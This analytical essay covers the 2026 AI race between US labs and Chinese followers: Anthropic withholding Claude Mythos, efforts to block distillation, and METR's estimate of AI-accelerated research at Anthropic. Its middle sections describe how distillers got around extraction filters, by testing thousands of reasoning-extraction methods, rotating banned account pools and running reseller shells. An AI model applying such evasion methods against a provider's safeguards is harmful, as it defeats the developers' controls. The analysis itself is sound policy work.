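In 2026 Anthropic kept its best model from the public for more than three months, and US developers made their public models harder to copy. Both changes should set back an anchored follower but not an independent one. It is still hard to tell whether the Chinese developers are anchored or independent, because the delay was fairly short, the restrictions are recent, and several other things changed at the same time.

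### How long did Anthropic hold Mythos back?

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a review of the model's behaviour. On 7 April the company offered it to selected partners for defensive security work. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it had decided against general release because of the model's "large increase in capabilities", and that it would use its findings to inform the safeguards on later models.

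The public got a comparable model on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Fortune). Anthropic also launched Claude Mythos 5, an update of Mythos Preview that it kept restricted. According to *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the two new models are identical except that Fable 5 limits its answers on subjects including security, biology, chemistry and distillation. But scaling01 thought Fable 5 was more likely a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. Either way, Fable 5 and Mythos Preview are about equally capable, with ECI scores of 160 and an estimated 161.

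Partners therefore waited six weeks for a Mythos-level model, and the public waited 15 weeks. Fable 5 seems to have been the first public model at that level from any developer, since GPT-5.5, which was out by early June, scored only about 158.

Anthropic's 15-week wait may not be much longer than normal. OpenAI took nearly four months to release o3 after announcing it. The added delay was nine weeks if Anthropic usually takes six weeks, or about six weeks if it usually takes two months.

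The capability gap was large while it lasted. In late February, the best public model had an ECI of about 155, while Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview, which scored nearly six points higher. That difference is about five months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. Anthropic wrote in its risk report that it was using the model heavily for coding and generating data.

The public still can't use much of Mythos's hacking capability, because Fable 5's safeguards block it and Mythos 5 isn't publicly available.

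Less is known about OpenAI's release delays. In July scaling01 supposed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back finished, stronger models, GPT-6 and Fable 5.1, because the law on releasing models with hacking and weapons-related skills was uncertain. Fable 5.1 reached Amazon's cloud service on 1 September, so if scaling01 was right, Anthropic held it for at least six weeks. GPT-6 Astra was public by 24 October, when Franzen compared it with a new Kimi model, but scaling01 had no date for when OpenAI finished GPT-6, so the length of any delay is unknown.

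Followers didn't have Fable 5 continuously after June either. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a notice, below the launch of Fable 5.1, that the company has restored access to Fable 5. An interruption would have given copiers less time with the model, but how much less depends on its dates.

### Did a Chinese model match Mythos first?

No Chinese model came close to Mythos Preview before Fable 5 was public. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored 151.6, more than nine points below Mythos Preview, a gap equal to about eight months of frontier progress. DeepSeek V4 also came out that spring. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek's own technical paper placed V4 about three to six months behind the best models. The technical paper compared V4's reasoning and agent skills with those of GPT-5.2, Gemini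 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, not with those of Mythos Preview.

This isn't evidence that Chinese developers depend on copying, though. An independent follower nine months behind the internal frontier wouldn't have reached Mythos's level until late November. To match it before 9 June, a follower would have had to be less than three and a half months behind Anthropic's internal models, and hardly anyone thinks a Chinese developer was that close.

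Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, 37 days after Fable 5. Its preliminary ECI was 155.5, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2, which barely overlaps with Fable 5's range of 158 to 165. But K3 matched or beat Fable 5 at designing web pages and at writing fast code for AI chips. Five weeks was probably too short for Moonshot to teach K3 those skills using Fable 5, though it could have used older Claude models.

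Some broader comparisons showed the gap closing. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, reports estimates by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence that Chinese models were 9% behind American ones in May and 6% behind in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%.

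scaling01 thought that the leaders' held-back models explained the apparent catch-up in July. That fits the timing, but a hold-back should narrow the public gap for both kinds of follower at first. Bloomberg Intelligence pointed instead to the strength of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 at coding and to Kimi.

Percentage gaps also depend heavily on the choice of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released on 23 October, went from 5% behind the best closed model to 21% behind when Artificial Analysis revised its index four days later.

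### How are the July forecasts holding up?

In July scaling01 forecast when Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's estimated ECI of 161. One forecast extends the trend of the best Chinese models, and the others extend the steeper trends of Moonshot and Z.ai. The table adds the time to each central date from Fable 5's release and from when Anthropic's staff first had Mythos.

| Trend | Central date | 90% range | Months after Fable 5's release | Months after first internal use of Mythos |
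|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 | 6.5 | 9.9 |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 | 6.7 | 10.2 |
| Best Chinese models | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 | 8.9 | 12.4 |

None of the forecasts' central dates had arrived by early December, so it is too soon to call any of the forecasts wrong. The latest scores also come from a different index. 祁 points out that no Chinese model was in the top ten of the Artificial Analysis ranking in December, and that the highest, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 12th. But many of the models above it are newer than Mythos Preview, and a model could be well behind Claude Fable 5.2 and still level with Mythos as it was in February.

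Some evidence suggests that Moonshot has already matched Mythos. According to EconoTimes, citing a ranking called the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of an unnamed US model. Counting back 93 days from K3.1 Pro's launch gives 22 July, six weeks after Fable 5 came out. If the unnamed model was the best available on that date, it was at least as good as Fable 5, and Moonshot matched Mythos within eight months of Anthropic first using it internally, earlier than any of the central forecasts. If the unnamed model was a cheaper or more specialised one, the comparison is not evidence that Moonshot has matched Mythos.

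Placing Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own trend gives a similar result. The trend reaches 161 on 23 December and rises by 13.8 points a year, so a model on it in late October would score a little under 159. That is slightly below Fable 5, but the difference could easily be within the uncertainty in the scores.

### How did the US restrict copying?

A developer can keep selling access to its models while trying to make their outputs less useful to a rival. Of the ways China gains from US AI, tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may have a large effect and is relatively fixable. Anthropic described four kinds of defence in its September 2026 report.

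The most direct way to restrict copying was to hide more of the model's reasoning. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full trace. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new accounts from changing earlier parts of a conversation, which some copiers had done to make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning.

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic also strengthened the filters that detect extraction attempts. When it is confident that a set of requests belongs to a distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. It tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can act against the whole network. Customers who show signs of reselling access, or of working from an unsupported country such as China, may have to prove their identity.

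Developers also began to share information. By May, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had set up a mechanism for coordinating against distillation, according to Fudan University. Sharing matters because a copier can spread its requests over several companies, so each company sees only some of them. But CNAS found that legal constraints and privacy rules restricted what the companies could tell each other about attacks in progress.

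Developers also have trouble detecting copying through cloud companies. A customer who uses Claude through Amazon's cloud sends requests to Amazon, which promises not to share them with the model's developer. CNAS adds that cloud companies have less reason to worry about copying, since they profit from offering many developers' models, including open models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot.

The US government mostly issued warnings and proposals. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify, punish and deter unauthorised distillation. The White House memo came the next day and previewed steps to help companies defend themselves. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported that the administration made fresh threats after Kimi K3's release.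 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that illicitly train on American models' outputs, according to UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*, a Mexican university's summary of a July newspaper article. Such threats might deter companies with foreign customers or investors, but they don't in themselves make models harder to copy.

### Did the restrictions reduce copying?

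The best evidence that a restriction worked is Zhipu's failure to extract hacking skills from Fable. Anthropic says that only one case of misuse in its September report, a distillation case, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. It also saw no attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, so that case was presumably Zhipu's attempt on Fable. The safeguards protected Fable, but Zhipu continued its campaign on other US models.

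Other developers adapted in similar ways. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Another developer, which Anthropic doesn't name, tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different method of extracting Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's defences stopped the vast majority, but the developer then used the successful methods in a larger campaign. It needed only one repeatable method, and a defence that stopped 99.9% of the methods it tested would still have let about 12 through.

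Anthropic says MiniMax set up a shell company that sells access to American models and has no obvious link to MiniMax. The service offers Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax built the service to collect customers' conversations for training. Filters that look for extraction attempts would have trouble catching this traffic, because the customers are asking ordinary questions for their own purposes.

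Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges in February and about 190 million in September, most of which took place between May and July. Some of the increase may come from better detection. But DeepSeek's 12 million exchanges in two weeks of July came after Anthropic had strengthened its filters for Fable 5, so the filters hadn't stopped large campaigns against its other models.

The counts end too early to cover Fable 5.1's protections, which arrived in September. In October Anthropic was reported to have turned away trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic, roughly as much as it had earlier caught them collecting. That might be a large reduction in what distillers collect, but they may have sent some of the refused requests to other companies or through resellers.

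Restrictions can also lower the quality of copied data without reducing the amount. In Anthropic's experiment with Opus 4.8, the student model trained on summaries scored almost nine points lower on a software test than the one trained on full traces. A follower limited to summaries would lose part of the benefit of copying and have to make up for it with its own reinforcement learning, which takes time and compute.

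Even effective restrictions would take months to affect the followers' models. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only 52 days after Fable 5.1, and Moonshot could have collected its data before Fable 5.1 was released. The first Chinese models that depend on data collected under the new rules are likely to appear in early 2027.

### Where does the nine-month gap come from?

The most quotable sign of a widening gap is Ahmed's headline of 27 November, according to which Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months" because of export controls, China's immature chip industry and the crackdown on distillation. The nine-month figure is an upper limit on a future gap and does not measure the present one.

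scaling01's July forecasts contain a similar number. They put Moonshot 8.6 months and Z.ai 8.8 months behind the launch of Mythos Preview, and the best Chinese models as a group 8.9 months behind the release of Fable 5. These are forward-looking gaps. Kimi K3's backward-looking gap on the same scale was only about five months, so anyone who compares nine months with the usual seven could mistake a change of method for a change in the race.

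祁's commentary on why American models have pulled ahead again starts from the 18-point gap on the Artificial Analysis index, half of which came from the October revision. 祁 suggests that the crackdown on distillation matters more than people think, because stronger American models used to give followers better teachers. But 祁 also notes that the Chinese companies haven't confirmed all of Anthropic's claims, and that a gap in one ranking could just reflect when each company last released a model.

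Warnings of a widening gap began before leaders held models back and restricted copying. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reports that in January officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu said publicly that China had little chance of catching up, and blamed US chip controls. One analyst suspected them of lobbying Beijing to let them buy powerful Nvidia chips, which would have given them a reason to sound pessimistic.

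Other measurements haven't moved much. In December Lambert still put the best Chinese open models four to six months behind. Even a true gap of nine months would be within the range of four to 14 months that Epoch AI has found since 2023. The measured gap may be smaller than the true one, however. *Epoch Capabilities Index* cites some evidence that developers of open models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models do.

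### Anchored or independent?

Holding a model back and making it harder to copy have different effects on the measured lag, because only the second lengthens an anchored follower's copying delay. The table compares these effects with those of the other changes in 2026.

| Change in 2026 | Anchored follower's measured lag | Independent follower's measured lag |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders wait longer to release | Unchanged in the end | Shrinks |
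| Leaders obstruct copying | Grows | Unchanged |
| Followers run short of chips | Grows | Grows |
| Leaders move to much larger models | Grows | Grows |
| Leaders' research speeds up | Unchanged if copying stays as easy | Grows |

A wider gap in late 2026 could therefore mean that an anchored follower is finding copying harder, that either kind of follower has too few chips, or that an independent follower faces a leader that has sped up. A steady gap could result from several of these effects cancelling out.

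Kimi K3's five-month lag, which got attention in July, can't settle the question either. K3 had reached the level of an OpenAI model from February, so its lag is counted from a release that came before the wait for Mythos could have mattered. Holding Mythos back affects the measured lag only once a Chinese model reaches the level of Fable 5.

Even then, the two kinds of follower would be hard to tell apart. If Moonshot copies at the speed implied by K3's lag, it should match Fable 5's score of 160 about 5.3 months after 9 June, in mid-November. If it does its own research and continues on its trend, it should reach that score in late November. These dates are less than two weeks apart, which is hard to detect when Moonshot left more than three months between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. A year-long hold-back would have separated the predictions much better.

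A shortage of chips is the most serious alternative explanation for any slowdown. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers in the summer because of what UDLAP's summary calls a "massive compute shortage". A company that can't serve all its customers probably has to limit its experiments too. The summary also quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who argues that export controls have slowed China's AI expansion without stopping it.

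The leaders have also been moving to bigger models. Mythos is rumoured to have about ten trillion parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, and scaling01 reports that SpaceX, OpenAI and Meta are working on models of similar size to Mythos. scaling01 thinks it's plausible that Chinese developers caught up with the previous generation just as US developers moved on to the next. A Chinese developer would need a much larger base model to follow them, and it can't get one by collecting the leaders' outputs.

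Holding a model back may also speed up the leader. Anthropic could use Mythos Preview to write code and generate training data for three and a half months while its rivals had nothing as good. 祁 expects this to matter more as AI does more of the leaders' research. On this view, holding a model back sets a follower back by more than the delay itself, because the leader has moved further ahead by the time the follower can begin copying.

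Hacking should be a better test, since the leaders have withheld much of their models' hacking ability for longer. An anchored follower's hacking ability should stall near the level of the models it can still copy, while an independent follower's should keep rising. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on the government institutes' public hacking test, but both were far behind the best US models. Copying could also explain K3's progress, because Zhipu's switch to other models shows that some public models were easier to learn hacking from than Fable.

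Kimi K3.1 Pro might have provided clearer evidence if Moonshot had released it unchanged. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro: Near the Frontier, With Its Hacking Skills Deliberately Trimmed*, Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. Moonshot evidently thought the original model was good enough at hacking to be worth restricting. A low score from the released version could therefore reflect that reduction, and outside testers would need the original version to find out how far its hacking skills had progressed.

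## Would followers slow down if the leaders did?

tilmanr and Schaeffer think that if US companies slowed down even though the US couldn't reach a deal with China, the gap that would matter is the one between American and Chinese developers during the slowdown. Today's gap comes from a period when the leaders were going at full speed, so they think it is the wrong number to use in arguing against a slowdown. People often use it that way, reasoning that if Chinese developers are only seven months behind, they would presumably take the lead within a year of any pause.

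How much followers would slow down depends on how much of their progress is homegrown and how much derives from the US, and nobody has measured that split. Suppose a follower is 10.5 ECI points behind the leader's best internal model, which is nine months of progress at 14 points a year. If the leader stops and the follower keeps improving at that rate by itself, it catches up in nine months. If only half of its progress is homegrown and the rest stops, catching up takes 18 months, and if only a quarter is homegrown, it takes three years.

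If American labs slowed down, smuggled chips and returning researchers would still be as useful to Chinese labs as before. Companies that sell practice tasks for training might even look for more Chinese customers if American ones bought less. Distillation, however, depends much more directly on what the leaders do next.

### What exactly would the leaders stop?

The table shows where the two followers from the earlier worked example would be after a year. Both start nine months behind the leaders' internal models and seven months behind their public ones. The figures show each follower's position relative to the leaders' best model, released or not, in months of progress at the leaders' old pace.

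| What the leaders do | Anchored follower | Independent follower |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 9 behind | 9 behind |
| Stop releasing but keep developing | 14 behind | 9 behind |
| Stop developing but keep selling access | Level | 3 ahead |
| Stop both | 2 behind | 3 ahead |

If the leaders stop releasing models but keep developing them, neither follower overtakes them. The independent follower does pass the best public model after seven months, and newspapers would probably report that China had taken the lead. The leaders might then feel pressure to resume releases, even though holding models back hadn't reduced their capability. They would lose customers by holding back, however, and a developer that loses enough revenue can't keep paying for research.

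If the leaders stop developing but keep selling access, they also release the models they have already finished. The anchored follower catches up after nine months and then stalls, because its teacher has stopped improving. The independent follower keeps improving past that level. This is the worst of the three cases for the leaders' relative position, since any follower with access can use their best models as teachers, graders and programmers throughout the pause.

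If the leaders stop both, their last two months of work stay private and the anchored follower stalls just short of it. The independent follower still overtakes them, as before. If the leaders also withdrew the models already on sale, the anchored follower would be two to nine months behind, depending on how many outputs it had saved, but the leaders would cut off every paying customer.

The fear that followers would overtake the leaders during a pause is justified only if the leaders stop developing models and the followers can make some progress without them. Even then, the leaders would have more time than the measured lag implies, because followers would have to surpass their unreleased models too.

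Theft could change this, because an anchored follower that stole an unreleased model would go from 14 months behind to level with the leader. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can acquire it by distilling models, stealing their weights or copying algorithmic secrets. Parrack, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, sees this as a reason to slow down, because US developers need time to improve their security.

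### Slowing down without stopping

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing AI development without halting training. He writes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company, followed by coordinated limits among developers in democracies and, as far as possible, agreements with authoritarian governments. He says that coordinated pacing needn't mean giving up the American lead.

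In the model used here, an anchored follower, which only copies the leaders, would slow down with them, but an independent follower could keep up its own pace. If the leaders slowed to half their old pace, the independent follower would draw level in 18 months, compared with nine if they stopped entirely. If they slowed to three quarters of their old pace, it would need three years. The anchored follower would never draw level and would stay nine months behind. But at half speed, nine months of progress is about five ECI points instead of 10.5, so the leaders' lead in capability would still halve.

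Amodei proposes slowing the followers down as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first, and restates a plan that combines talks with China and continued export controls on chips. Chip controls slow the progress followers make on their own, which restrictions on distillation can't do. Amodei also concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Some of that acceleration must come from competition, but copying would also speed up the field.

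A speed limit on AI development also has to be based on something measurable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers commit to common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any post-training. In a response to the proposal, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says he thinks pretraining loss is a useful research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

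The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, so a leader that stayed under a limit on loss alone could still make its models much better at coding or science through post-training. Followers do much of their distilling in their own post-training, so they could keep learning from those improvements. The limit might therefore slow the leader's progress but do little to slow the part that followers copy most easily.

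### Could Chinese developers keep going by themselves?

Critics of the anchoring argument think followers have enough resources of their own to keep advancing if the leaders slowed down. *Gwern on creating your own AI race*, a forum post about China as a fast follower, quotes an observer who found "quiet confidence" in China that the country wouldn't fall far behind. The observer mentions national plans for data centres, electricity and domestic chips. But confidence about future chips is weak evidence about what Chinese developers could do in a pause that began now.

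Developers with little compute can try to use it more efficiently, which Epoch AI says is how DeepSeek got so close to OpenAI, at least on some benchmarks, with a fraction of the training compute. 祁 also credits DeepSeek with a lot of original work, and adds that American developers have absorbed Chinese ideas about efficiency. If so, Chinese developers would still have their own methods during a US pause, even without new American work to learn from.

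Parrack argues that the US has room to slow down because it has more AI compute than China. The US has about nine times as much overall, and a leading US developer has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, because many experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that when both sides have equally capable models, 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. On that estimate, a leader could slow to a little over half its full speed before a self-reliant Chinese developer began to gain on it.

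This estimate is hard to reconcile with the record. A developer that did research at half the leader's speed, without any help, would fall further behind every year. Yet the lag Epoch AI has measured since 2023 has moved up and down without growing steadily. Either Chinese developers gain a lot from copying the leaders, or their shortage of compute hurts them less than Parrack's figure implies. Parrack's estimate is also for research in which AI does much of the work, so it may fit the next few years better than the last few.

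Kaplan's post contains some support for the second explanation. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. That is at most 25 times Epoch's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025. backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that this looked like "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models.

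Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan's statement covers most of the Claude models and is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more. The figure also excludes the experiments that come before a training run. A Chinese developer might be able to afford the final run for a Claude-like model but not the research that produced the recipe, and would then still need to copy the recipe from someone.

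Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, rejects the claim that pacing American development would let China "win the AI race", arguing that it is based on a misreading of Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the mistaken Cold War belief that the Soviet Union had far more missiles than the US.

### Do short lags mean that power will be spread widely?

People also conclude from short lags that no single developer will dominate. If half a dozen companies are within months of the leader, it seems likely that some always will be, and that no company can use AI to get far ahead of the rest.

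How safe this conclusion is depends on why the followers are close. Imagine five followers, each with a 70% chance of keeping up over the next few years. If their chances are independent of each other, the probability that at least one keeps up is

$$1 - 0.3^5 = 99.8\%$$

Now suppose that all five keep up only as long as the leader goes on releasing its best models, and that there is a 70% chance it will. The probability that at least one keeps up is then 70%, and adding fifty more followers of the same kind wouldn't raise it.

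Real followers fall somewhere between these cases. Even those that never distil share some weaknesses with those that do, such as a reliance on American-designed chips. One leader can't hold followers back if a rival releases an equally good model. But anchored followers can't check the power of a leader that keeps its best models for itself, because they can match only what it has released.

Released capability still spreads widely. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic past $65 billion in annualised revenue. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't take them back. If a leader stopped releasing models tomorrow, many organisations could still run models about as capable as GLM-5.3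 and Kimi K3.

Those organisations could also use the models for AI research. A follower seven months behind the public frontier has a model about as useful for research as the one the leader was selling seven months ago. The follower could be anchored while it catches up and become more independent afterwards. If the leaders stop developing but keep selling access, the anchored follower catches up after nine months and then stalls. If, instead of stalling, it could do research at a little over half the leaders' old speed, as Parrack's estimate implies, it would be about six weeks ahead by the end of the year.

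The US would still have an advantage over China if their models were equally good. Parrack argues that it could run about nine times as many AI workers. If China used half of its compute for research and the US matched that amount, the US would have 17 times as much compute left for everything else. American compute is divided among competing companies, so this advantage would matter most in a conflict that made them work together.

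### What if the leader's own models speed up its research?

The more useful models become for AI research, the more the leader gains from having them before its followers do.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent the 11 weeks to 29 October 2026 inside Anthropic, with a team equivalent to two or three full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work.

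METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

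METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes probably mattered in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Lorica adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may be smaller for messier work.

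Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the project, estimates what it would take to double the pace of AI progress in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so if training compute grows no faster than before, researchers must find improvements two to three times as fast. They also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so effective labour must increase by a factor of four to nine. Cotra raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at a factor of about 12.

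If the leader doubles its speed, an anchored follower stays nine months behind the leader's internal models, but those nine months now contain 21 points of progress instead of 10.5. Each month of release delay also puts the follower twice as many points behind. An independent follower that continues at the old speed is even further behind after a year, at 24.5 points. Yet its internal lag, which measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, has grown only from nine months to 10.5. Published lags could therefore look much the same for a year after the balance between leader and follower has changed.

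The summer of 2026 may have been such a time. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July and was within weeks of the frontier on some indexes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, which a comparison of released models could not have shown.

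Followers would share in the acceleration if they could use the same models soon after the leaders did, by buying access or copying them. 祁 worries that this route is closing while leaders get more and more research help from their own models. The leaders would then progress faster than the followers, and their lead would grow by itself instead of staying at a fairly steady number of months. 祁 adds that there isn't yet enough evidence that this has happened.

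On Lambert's podcast in September, JS Denain of Epoch AI said the figures OpenAI and Anthropic had published weren't strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration was imminent. Denain was most struck that OpenAI's researchers were doubling their spending on its coding tool every month, but thought this might partly reflect a switch from ChatGPT. METR's report came out six weeks later with better data. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. Mowshowitz allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck METR didn't observe.

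Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It may have had other reasons, but if it meant what it said, it believes rivals could speed up just by reading about how Anthropic works, without access to its models.
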